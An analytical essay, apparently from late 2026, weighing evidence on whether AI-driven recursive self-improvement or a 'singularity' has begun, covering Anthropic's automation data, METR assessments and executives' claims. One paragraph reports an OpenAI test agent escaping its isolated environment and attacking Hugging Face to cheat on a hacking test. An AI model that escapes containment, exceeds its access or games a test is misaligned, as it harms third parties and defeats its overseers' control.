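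Test scores cannot show whether a runaway has begun. The most relevant evidence is about the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before.

The speed of the rise in hacking surprised experts. AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards, but it was wrong about the date and could still imagine what would follow. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations straight away to reassess their defences, which suggests it understood what was coming well enough to give advice.

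These results give no evidence that AI ability will become infinite at a finite date. The doubling time has roughly halved since METR's earlier estimate, but one halving is not enough to tell whether the doubling time will keep shrinking fast enough to make the curve hyperbolic.

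## How much of AI research AI now does

A sudden rise in AI ability becomes a runaway only if it makes the next rise come sooner or makes it larger. That could happen if the improved AI took over much of AI research. The most detailed public figures on this come from Anthropic. They show that AI now does much of the work there, but they provide much less evidence about whether its models improve faster as a result.

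### Eight times as much code

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a collection of internal data. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic also gives the eightfold figure relative to 2021 to 2025, although output had already begun to climb in 2025. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

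Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, adds that if every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and meetings, that work limits how much code anyone can produce. An engineer who used to spend half the week on such work could at most double their output, even if writing code took no time. For output to rise eightfold, coding must have taken up at least seven eighths of the week. Few engineers spend that much time coding, so the extra code probably includes a lot that nobody would have thought worth writing before. Some of it is useful, though. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

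In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people are poor at judging such gains. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey at the company for its sample size and framing, and noted that its own research had found such answers hard to calibrate.

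Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not show how much faster AI was improving, because experiments also need computers, which don't run faster when the staff do. The safety organisation Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. It reads another group's model as requiring about eight times, and Anthropic had suggested something like forty. Depending on which estimate is right, a fourfold gain could mean that progress had nearly doubled or that it had hardly changed.

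The tests of research ability are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but the models and the people all started with the same code.

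In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

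Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, this second copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

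### The automation levels

In September Anthropic began to measure its own automation more systematically, as it describes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where AI does the task with no human involvement. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "AI leads", people give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work.

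Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Over 90% of the work had reached the level of collaboration or higher, but none had reached level 5. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* that about 30,000 AI agents were working at the company at the same time.

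To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Anthropic was therefore relying on its own AI to grade its AI, although it has since given outside evaluators access to its staff and data.

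The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a sudden jump, but a modest improvement in ability could have carried many tasks across the threshold for level 4 at once, as with the all-or-nothing scores in hacking. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends the trend and expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This extrapolation is risky because the remaining tasks may be much further from the threshold.

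### The last tenth of the work

The work that AI doesn't do can limit the speed of the whole process, as Thorstad and others have argued. Suppose developing a new model takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. Only people can do the other 10 days' worth, and they work no faster than before.

| AI's speed on its share of the work | Days for AI's share | Days for the human share | Total | Overall speed-up |
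|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people's | 90 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Twice as fast | 45 | 10 | 55 | 1.8 times |
| Ten times as fast | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 times |
| A hundred times as fast | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
| Instantaneous | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 times |

However good the AI becomes at its share of the work, the project takes at least 10 days. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. A tenfold speedup in development is an enormous change, but it happens only once. Once AI is a hundred times as fast as people at its share, any further improvement saves less than a day, so the next jump arrives hardly any sooner than the last.

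A runaway would require the human share to shrink as well. If each new model halved the work people still did, their share would fall from 10 days to 5, then 2½, then 1¼, and an AI that did its own share instantly would make the project 10, 20, 40 and then 80 times as fast. The important figures are therefore how much work people still have to do and how quickly that amount is falling.

By the same arithmetic, if all the tasks had taken equally long and the 26% that Claude led now took no time, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times faster, because the other 74% would still have to be done. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because the work it leads still takes time.

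Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. An engineer who once spent 10% of the week reviewing code would need 80% of the week to review eight times as much with the same care, and the whole week to review ten times as much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem across the company. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their week to read everything their agents produced, so they have started building tools to keep track of it instead.

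Companies can sometimes use AI to ease a bottleneck such as code review. Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The checks reduce the burden on human reviewers but can't replace them yet, since they would have missed the other two thirds.

### Narayanan's chain

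The September figures led to much speculation about an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied that people were conflating several different things: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Each can happen without the next. A researcher may delegate an experiment to Claude and still have to correct its work. Claude may run every experiment perfectly while people decide which ones are worth running. A company may run far more experiments without learning much more from them.

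Narayanan's main evidence is what happened to software engineering. AI can now write nearly all the code at many companies, which many people in 2025 expected would make software output explode and leave engineers obsolete. These companies still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. Some have found that the code is hard to maintain and that their staff are burning out. He expects much the same at AI companies as the share of work at level 4 approaches 100%.

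This precedent is a strong argument against treating a high level of automation as an explosion in itself. It is a weaker guide to AI research, because a company that uses AI to write payroll software doesn't get a better AI from it. Anthropic does, and can use the new model to build the next one, so AI research could repeat many times a gain that software engineering has had only once.

Narayanan also describes what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI may make this worse, because researchers who all consult similar models will have more similar ideas. People also tend to aim for more papers and experiments rather than more progress, because papers and experiments can be counted immediately, while progress becomes clear only years later. AI research is partly protected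 from this because a company can test a new model within days, but a model can improve at what the tests measure while improving much less at everything else.

Narayanan's most important claim is about level 5, where he expects that AI could do every task someone can specify and progress would still not jump. People would do the essential but hard-to-describe work between tasks, such as, perhaps, noticing that two teams' results contradict each other. On this view, the last 10 days in the table never fall to zero. He thinks this is fortunate because it gives people regular chances to keep control, and he would rather governments regulate fully closed loops of self-improvement than limit computing power.

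Anthropic had anticipated part of this objection in June, arguing that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Important new ideas arrive years apart, and in between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic said Claude does this kind of work well, so each researcher could direct far more of it even if Claude never developed good judgment about which problems matter. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking a related point, that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

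These replies are convincing about speed, but they don't establish a runaway. If people always have to set the direction, research might become ten times faster and then stay at that pace. Anthropic expects something close to this, with AI development largely automated and people still choosing directions and judging results. A runaway would require AI to acquire the judgment that people still supply. The gain from 51% to 64% in choosing next steps suggests that it may be acquiring some, but the 20% on the other set of moments suggests that it still lacked much of it in April.

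Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, accepts part of the sceptics' case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has long argued that today's models lack basic abilities to learn and are less productive as a result. He and the sceptics disagree about how long that will remain true.

### Whether progress has sped up

Ramez Naam doubts that much has happened so far. He made his case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says the post concludes that no such explosion is imminent. Naam's later comparison of METR's chart with the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google supports this. If the length of real tasks that AI can handle grows much more slowly than test results, a steep rise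 in test scores may bring only a small rise in useful research.

The best answer to both sceptics is a measurement of progress itself. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index of ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

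The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if the speed of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

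A sceptic could answer that AI ability made one large jump without changing the pace of research. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a line that rises steadily, jumps at Mythos Preview and then continues at the old rate. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because they continue the steeper climb and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. His reasoning is sound, but it depends on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

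The public also has to take much of METR's other evidence on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep the details from other AI developers. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment for the work.

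The company has conflicting interests, however, because rapid progress may attract investors but also brings a company closer to its own danger thresholds. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold.

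Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably the main reason. Narayanan's link between automation and faster progress seems to have held there, at least for tasks with clear answers. But a doubling of speed need not lead to further acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a similar change in April 2024, when the best scores began to rise nearly twice as fast. The change came around the time developers introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning. People came up with those methods, and the faster pace didn't immediately produce another speedup.

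### What a runaway would look like

Suppose a company takes twelve months to build a model and then, with that model's help, six months to build the next, which is better by the same amount. If the speedup happens only once, every later model also takes six months. If it is a runaway, the build times keep halving, to three months, then six weeks, then three weeks. The first two models take the same time in both cases, so METR's assessment, which covers one acceleration, can't show which is happening.

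The clearest sign of a runaway would be several accelerations in a row, each resulting from the improvement before it. A large new data centre or a clever idea from a human researcher can also shorten development, so the company would have to achieve these accelerations without hiring more researchers or buying more computers, or outsiders would have to be able to subtract the effect of doing so.

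A company could test the link directly by randomly assigning some research teams last year's model and the others the newest one, giving all of them the same computing budget. If the teams with the newest model improved AI no faster, the latest jump in ability would not be bringing the next one closer. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the advantage was growing or fading. The company should also record how many hours of human work each new model required. If that number levelled off, progress would run into the limit in the table. If it kept falling towards zero while the models kept improving, the human bottleneck would be disappearing.

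By this standard, no public evidence shows a runaway at Anthropic. A runaway would be a series of accelerations, and the evidence shows only one. In August, none of the kinds of task the company measured was at level 5, so people were still involved in all of them.

The figures that get the most attention are poor ways to detect a Singularity. The share of work that Claude leads can't exceed 100%, and it might reach that level while people still control the pace. Lines of code can multiply without affecting the next model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that tests of AI ability may not reflect how much automation is actually happening. They propose metrics for its extent and its effects, including whether people can still oversee the research as it speeds up.

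Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss is useful for following the pace of progress because it is the same kind of measurement for every model. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a runaway that worked mainly by improving that stage might not show up in the loss.

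Outsiders may also learn of a runaway late. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that nearly all the relevant information comes from what companies choose to release. In the example above, the third model arrives after 21 months if there is a runaway and after 24 if there isn't. Anyone who waited for a second acceleration before acting would see no sign of it until month 21, when the next model would be six weeks away.

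## Claims that the singularity began in 2026

In 2026, several technology executives said the singularity had begun. None offered evidence of a runaway, but most weren't claiming one. They meant things as different as a surge in new companies and a faster pace of science, so each claim needs to be checked against its own definition.

### Stripe's inflection

The most exact date comes from the payments company Stripe. On 19 August its leaders, including the founders Patrick and John Collison, wrote to investors about buying OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to different AI models. They said "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", though they called the singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term" (Stripe, 2026). They reported "a large inflection in long-run trends" and gave one example, "a huge increase in the rate of new firm creation".

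Kahn quotes the letter as stating that the world had entered the singularity on that date. The letter's actual wording is more modest, because "decided" makes the date a working assumption. The founders had already settled on it by late April, when Patrick Collison told two AI investors, in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, that the company had opened its conference on "day 119 of the singularity".

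Stripe later told Kahn that incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up companies in Delaware, had more than doubled starting in January. It also said that new sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50% on the year before, its biggest jump ever, and that the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 newcomer had at the same stage.

These figures could reflect a one-time step up or a change in growth rate. Suppose Atlas set up 2,000 companies a month throughout 2025 and has set up 4,000 a month since January 2026. If it still sets up 4,000 a month in 2027, the change was a single step, and the year-on-year increase will drop from 100% to zero. If it sets up 8,000 a month in 2027 and 16,000 in 2028, growth has sped up. The 2026 figures fit both cases. "Inflection" suggests faster growth, but Kahn describes sustained spikes that began in January, which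 sounds more like a step. Monthly figures would help to show which change occurred, but neither the letter nor Kahn's article includes them.

The change also looks smaller nationally. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis that found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones. Atlas now accounts for over a quarter of Delaware incorporations, so part of its doubling probably came from gaining a larger share of founders, or from serving the kind of founder who uses AI most.

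The surge could easily reverse. One person with an AI agent can start or abandon a firm cheaply. If AI services became expensive or customers lost interest, incorporations could fall back to their 2025 level within months. The newcomers' higher revenue is better evidence of a lasting change, but the oldest of those businesses had been with Stripe for less than a year.

FT Alphaville, the *Financial Times*'s finance blog, complained that Stripe discussed the singularity only in terms of company formation. It asked whether investors should imagine corporations as superintelligent beings capable of improving themselves, and whether Stripe was seeing "an epidemic of startups without customers". Revenue figures released later suggest that the startups do have customers. The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives agreed with the AI researcher François Chollet that the claim makes little sense if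 one takes "singularity" literally. Even on a looser reading, the newsletter would expect the economy to grow by at least 5% a year, but the US Congressional Budget Office forecasts less than 2%.

Annual growth of 5% is a low threshold by Hanson's standards. An economy growing at that rate doubles in 14 years, about the doubling time he gives for the whole industrial era.

Stripe's definition is too broad, as its critics say. It would include the spread of the internet in the 1990s and a deep recession, since both are large inflections in long-run trends. But Stripe did state its definition, so readers can see how little it was claiming.

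The founders also wrote that there is "no ceiling on the size of the global economy" and invited investors to imagine a "quadrillion-dollar world". A quadrillion dollars is less than ten times today's global output, and ordinary growth of 3% a year would get there in under 80 years. The founders calculated that the world would be 80% of the way there if everyone produced as much as the average Irish person. MBI Deep Dives points out that Irish output is a notoriously bad measure. It jumped 26% in 2015, far more than Irish people's lives changed, and much of the distortion comes from multinational companies moving patents and other intellectual property to Ireland.

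### Altman's exponential

On 25 July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless* that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains this as a claim that AI can now improve itself. That definition is the reporter's, and Altman's remarks in the article don't define the term. He talked about reaching a moment that he and his colleagues used to discuss at lunch without taking it seriously.

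Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* gives a better idea of what he meant. In it he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He sees progress as one exponential curve with no single tipping point, on which each new ability amazes people and then becomes routine. This view is coherent, but it makes the singularity impossible to date. As Modis said of Kurzweil's "knee", an exponential has no special point, so nothing about the curve makes July 2026 a better starting date than June 2025.

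On 6 December, Altman told another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Taken literally, this contradicts his July claim that the singularity had already begun, but he was probably using the word for two different things. In July he seems to have meant the present period of rapid progress, while in December he was talking about models much smarter than people and about "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted in August that the industry had not reached that stage, because people still chose the research goals.

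Altman doubts that full self-improvement would go well for people if companies simply switched it on. He wants limits on how fast and how far it can go, and on how much smarter than people AI can become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". If the limits worked, they would prevent the loss of understanding that many readers take to be Vinge's whole idea. Altman doesn't think the limits need to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too, a hope he shares with Kurzweil.

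Many people connected his July statement with an incident OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier. During a test of hacking ability, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group says that an escape would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

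Jackson is right about the incident, but his test is about control, and the main definitions don't require humans to lose control. A superhuman AI that obeyed every instruction could still meet them.

A University of Sydney article says "singularity" has "a precise meaning": machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and keeps improving itself. The article argues that today's AI can't make itself smarter, because a language model's network stops changing before anyone uses it. But the term is less precise than that, since Sandberg lists nine senses of it, and a model that never changes can still help engineers build its successor. The objection that current systems fall short of human intelligence is stronger, provided "intelligence" means ability across nearly all intellectual work.

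In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismisses the executives' claims because "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He adds that people could still switch the systems off, and that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people. The criticism about definitions applies to Altman, but not to everyone who has made such a claim.

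### Clark's faster science

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson lecture on 17 October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. The published text, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), defines the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people find it hard to keep up. Clark told the audience there was "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

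Clark supports this with a passage from Vinge's 1993 essay that starts "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", but Clark's own definition leaves out that condition. According to 虎嗅网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026), Clark told the audience that the world might one day have a billion virtual scientists, compared with about ten million human researchers today. Even if each was no cleverer than a good human researcher, a hundred times as many scientists might well produce discoveries faster than anyone could follow. That would be a singularity on Clark's definition, but not strong superhumanity in Vinge's sense.

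Clark first cites the year's results in mathematics. He also points to biology, where researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and identify possible drugs, some already in trials, and to robotics, where AI systems can increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely. He stresses that most of this work uses the same kind of general-purpose model, so one better model could speed up many fields at once. This resembles Hanson's picture of a rising sea that covers many tasks together.

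But AI could contribute to several sciences without speeding up science as a whole. Clark calls the examples "the first signs" that AI may be able to work at the frontier, and he expects the general speed-up "in the coming years". His evidence therefore supports a forecast of a speed-up better than a claim that it has begun. He notes that research productivity has been falling for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. A reversal of that trend, with more discoveries for the same effort in many fields, would be direct evidence for his claim.

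Mathematics could show such a reversal first, because a proof needs no laboratory. Medicine will take longer. Sanders reports that in September Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a lung drug it had created with AI, to the first patient in a 52-week trial that should enrol 320 patients. A more capable AI might have found the drug sooner, but it couldn't shorten the year needed to observe the drug's effects.

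### American output in 2030

Clark also told the IMF audience that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, compared with just over $30 trillion now. He admitted that this "sounds very outlandish", according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). The figure comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) that Anthropic's research institute published in September. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* converts the paper's results into 2025 dollars.

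| Scenario for 2030 | US output | Gain over no AI | Yearly growth | Share of tasks AI affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about $33.5 trillion | | 2.0% | |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 2.4% | 4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 5.4% | 12% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 15.4% | 30% |

Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a large collection of tasks. They make assumptions about how many tasks AI can help with, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity and how much of the work it does alone. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI can help with 14% of tasks and people use it for a tenth of those, so it affects about 1.4% of the work. In the extreme scenario, by 2030 it can help with half of all tasks and people use it for 60% of those, so it affects 30% of the work, a twentyfold rise in three and a half years. In that scenario, AI also more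 than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects and does nine tenths of them alone.

They write that the scenarios "are not predictions", and they give no probabilities. But 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026) presented the $44 trillion as Anthropic's prediction. At one point it also mistook 15.4%, the growth rate in 2030, for the total amount that the singularity would add to output.

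The extreme scenario also gives little support to Clark's main argument. He calls the present a singularity because AI is speeding up science, but in the scenario faster discovery adds little to output. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra output comes from machines doing existing kinds of work. Korinek and colleagues think they probably underestimate the effect of faster discovery, because they left out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. They say that for the same reason their model "cannot generate the singularities" found in some other economic models. In their model, both the reach of AI and its use follow S-shaped curves that level off.

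At 15.4% a year, the economy would double every 4½ years. That is about eight times as fast as with 2% growth, whereas Hanson's two past transitions sped up growth about 250-fold and 60-fold. It would still be an upheaval, with nearly 12% of workers unemployed and workers as a group earning only 0.5% more than they would have without AI, since owners of capital would receive most of the gains.

Clark may not regard this as the most likely future. *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (NPR, 2026) quotes him in September saying that the technology would get "really, really good", but he expected it to enter the economy more slowly. The extreme scenario requires rapid adoption as well as rapid progress. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought it was better read as a thought experiment, though others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate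 technology. *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Clark's figure alongside a finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that roughly four fifths of every group it questioned expected the world to have changed little by the end of 2030.

### Effects on the economy so far

AI has not yet visibly changed the economy as a whole. Korinek and colleagues call its effects on the labour market "relatively muted", although AI use has grown rapidly. In August FT Alphaville described the effects on productivity and employment as barely visible.

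Korinek and colleagues think the effects may stay small, as in the modest scenario, or may be only the start of something much larger. Existing institutions will need little change if the effects stay small, but governments may have to find new ways for people to get an income if AI greatly raises output while displacing workers.

The muted effects are strong evidence against the claim that the economy has already entered a new mode of growth, but much weaker evidence about the next few years. All three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and hardly diverge until after 2027, so the statistics in late 2026 would look much the same whether the country was heading for $34 trillion or $44 trillion.

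Altman doubts that output is the right measure. In December he said that AI would make things so cheap that GDP might fall while people's lives got much better. Clark, by contrast, expects AI to raise GDP.

Falling prices alone would not produce Altman's result. If the price of legal advice fell by 90% and people bought five times as much, spending would halve, but statisticians adjust for price changes and would record a fivefold rise in output. But GDP misses what people stop paying for. When a free chatbot replaces a paid lawyer, measured output can fall even if the client gets equally good advice. Weak GDP figures would therefore be strong evidence against Clark's extreme scenario but weaker evidence against Altman's singularity.

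### Musk, Hassabis and what the speakers have to gain

Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI developer, has said repeatedly since January that the singularity has begun. His reason, given in the summer, was that "AI is already superhuman at many things." That has been true for decades. Pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Vinge's test requires AI to surpass people in nearly everything that takes thought.

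Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has been more careful. IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026) reports that in May he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the main part is still ahead. He also predicted a change a hundred times as great as the industrial revolution.

All these speakers benefit from high expectations of AI. Stripe told investors that 88% of the companies on a *Forbes* list of 50 leading AI firms use its services, and it described staying private as a "growing advantage" in the singularity. IT之家 notes that OpenAI was planning to go public when Altman spoke in July. Anthropic was preparing to do the same when Clark gave his lecture, and 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) mentions reports that its expected valuation had just slipped from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. *Forbes* put Clark's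 fortune at $15.5 billion. In August, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's plan to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion, roughly the GDP of the United States.

These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, but they don't make the claims false. Clark left journalism in 2016, before he had worked for any AI company, because he thought AI mattered more than anything else. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, would profit as much as anyone from excitement about a singularity, yet he has played the idea down as speculation. Clark and Altman have both asked for rules that could slow their own companies. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise it, whether they are accurate or exaggerated.

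### A singularity without infinity or a jump

None of these claims involves a quantity that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the economic model Clark cites has built-in upper limits. Vinge and Kurzweil didn't expect a real infinity either.

Most of the claims also don't describe a sudden jump. Altman describes a smooth curve and Hassabis a slope, while Clark writes of the "early stages" of something that will take years. In the April conversation with the Collisons, Nat Friedman called the present "the slow part of the singularity". He explained that AI still improves slowly because the people who develop it have to make decisions, attend meetings and sleep. He expects progress to speed up sharply once AI can do their work. If he is right, that acceleration would be much closer to what Good meant by an explosion, and the executives have applied the word "singularity" to the period before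 it.

Only Stripe describes an abrupt change with a date, and that change was in the number of new companies, not the ability of AI. Daniel Gross, the other guest in April, suggested that the first three months of 2026 might count as the beginning for a different reason, because fears about safety had started to limit how fast businesses adopted AI. He also admitted that "we don't really know what a singularity is". The executives who say the Singularity has already begun offer little support for the view that a sudden jump in AI ability would be the Singularity.
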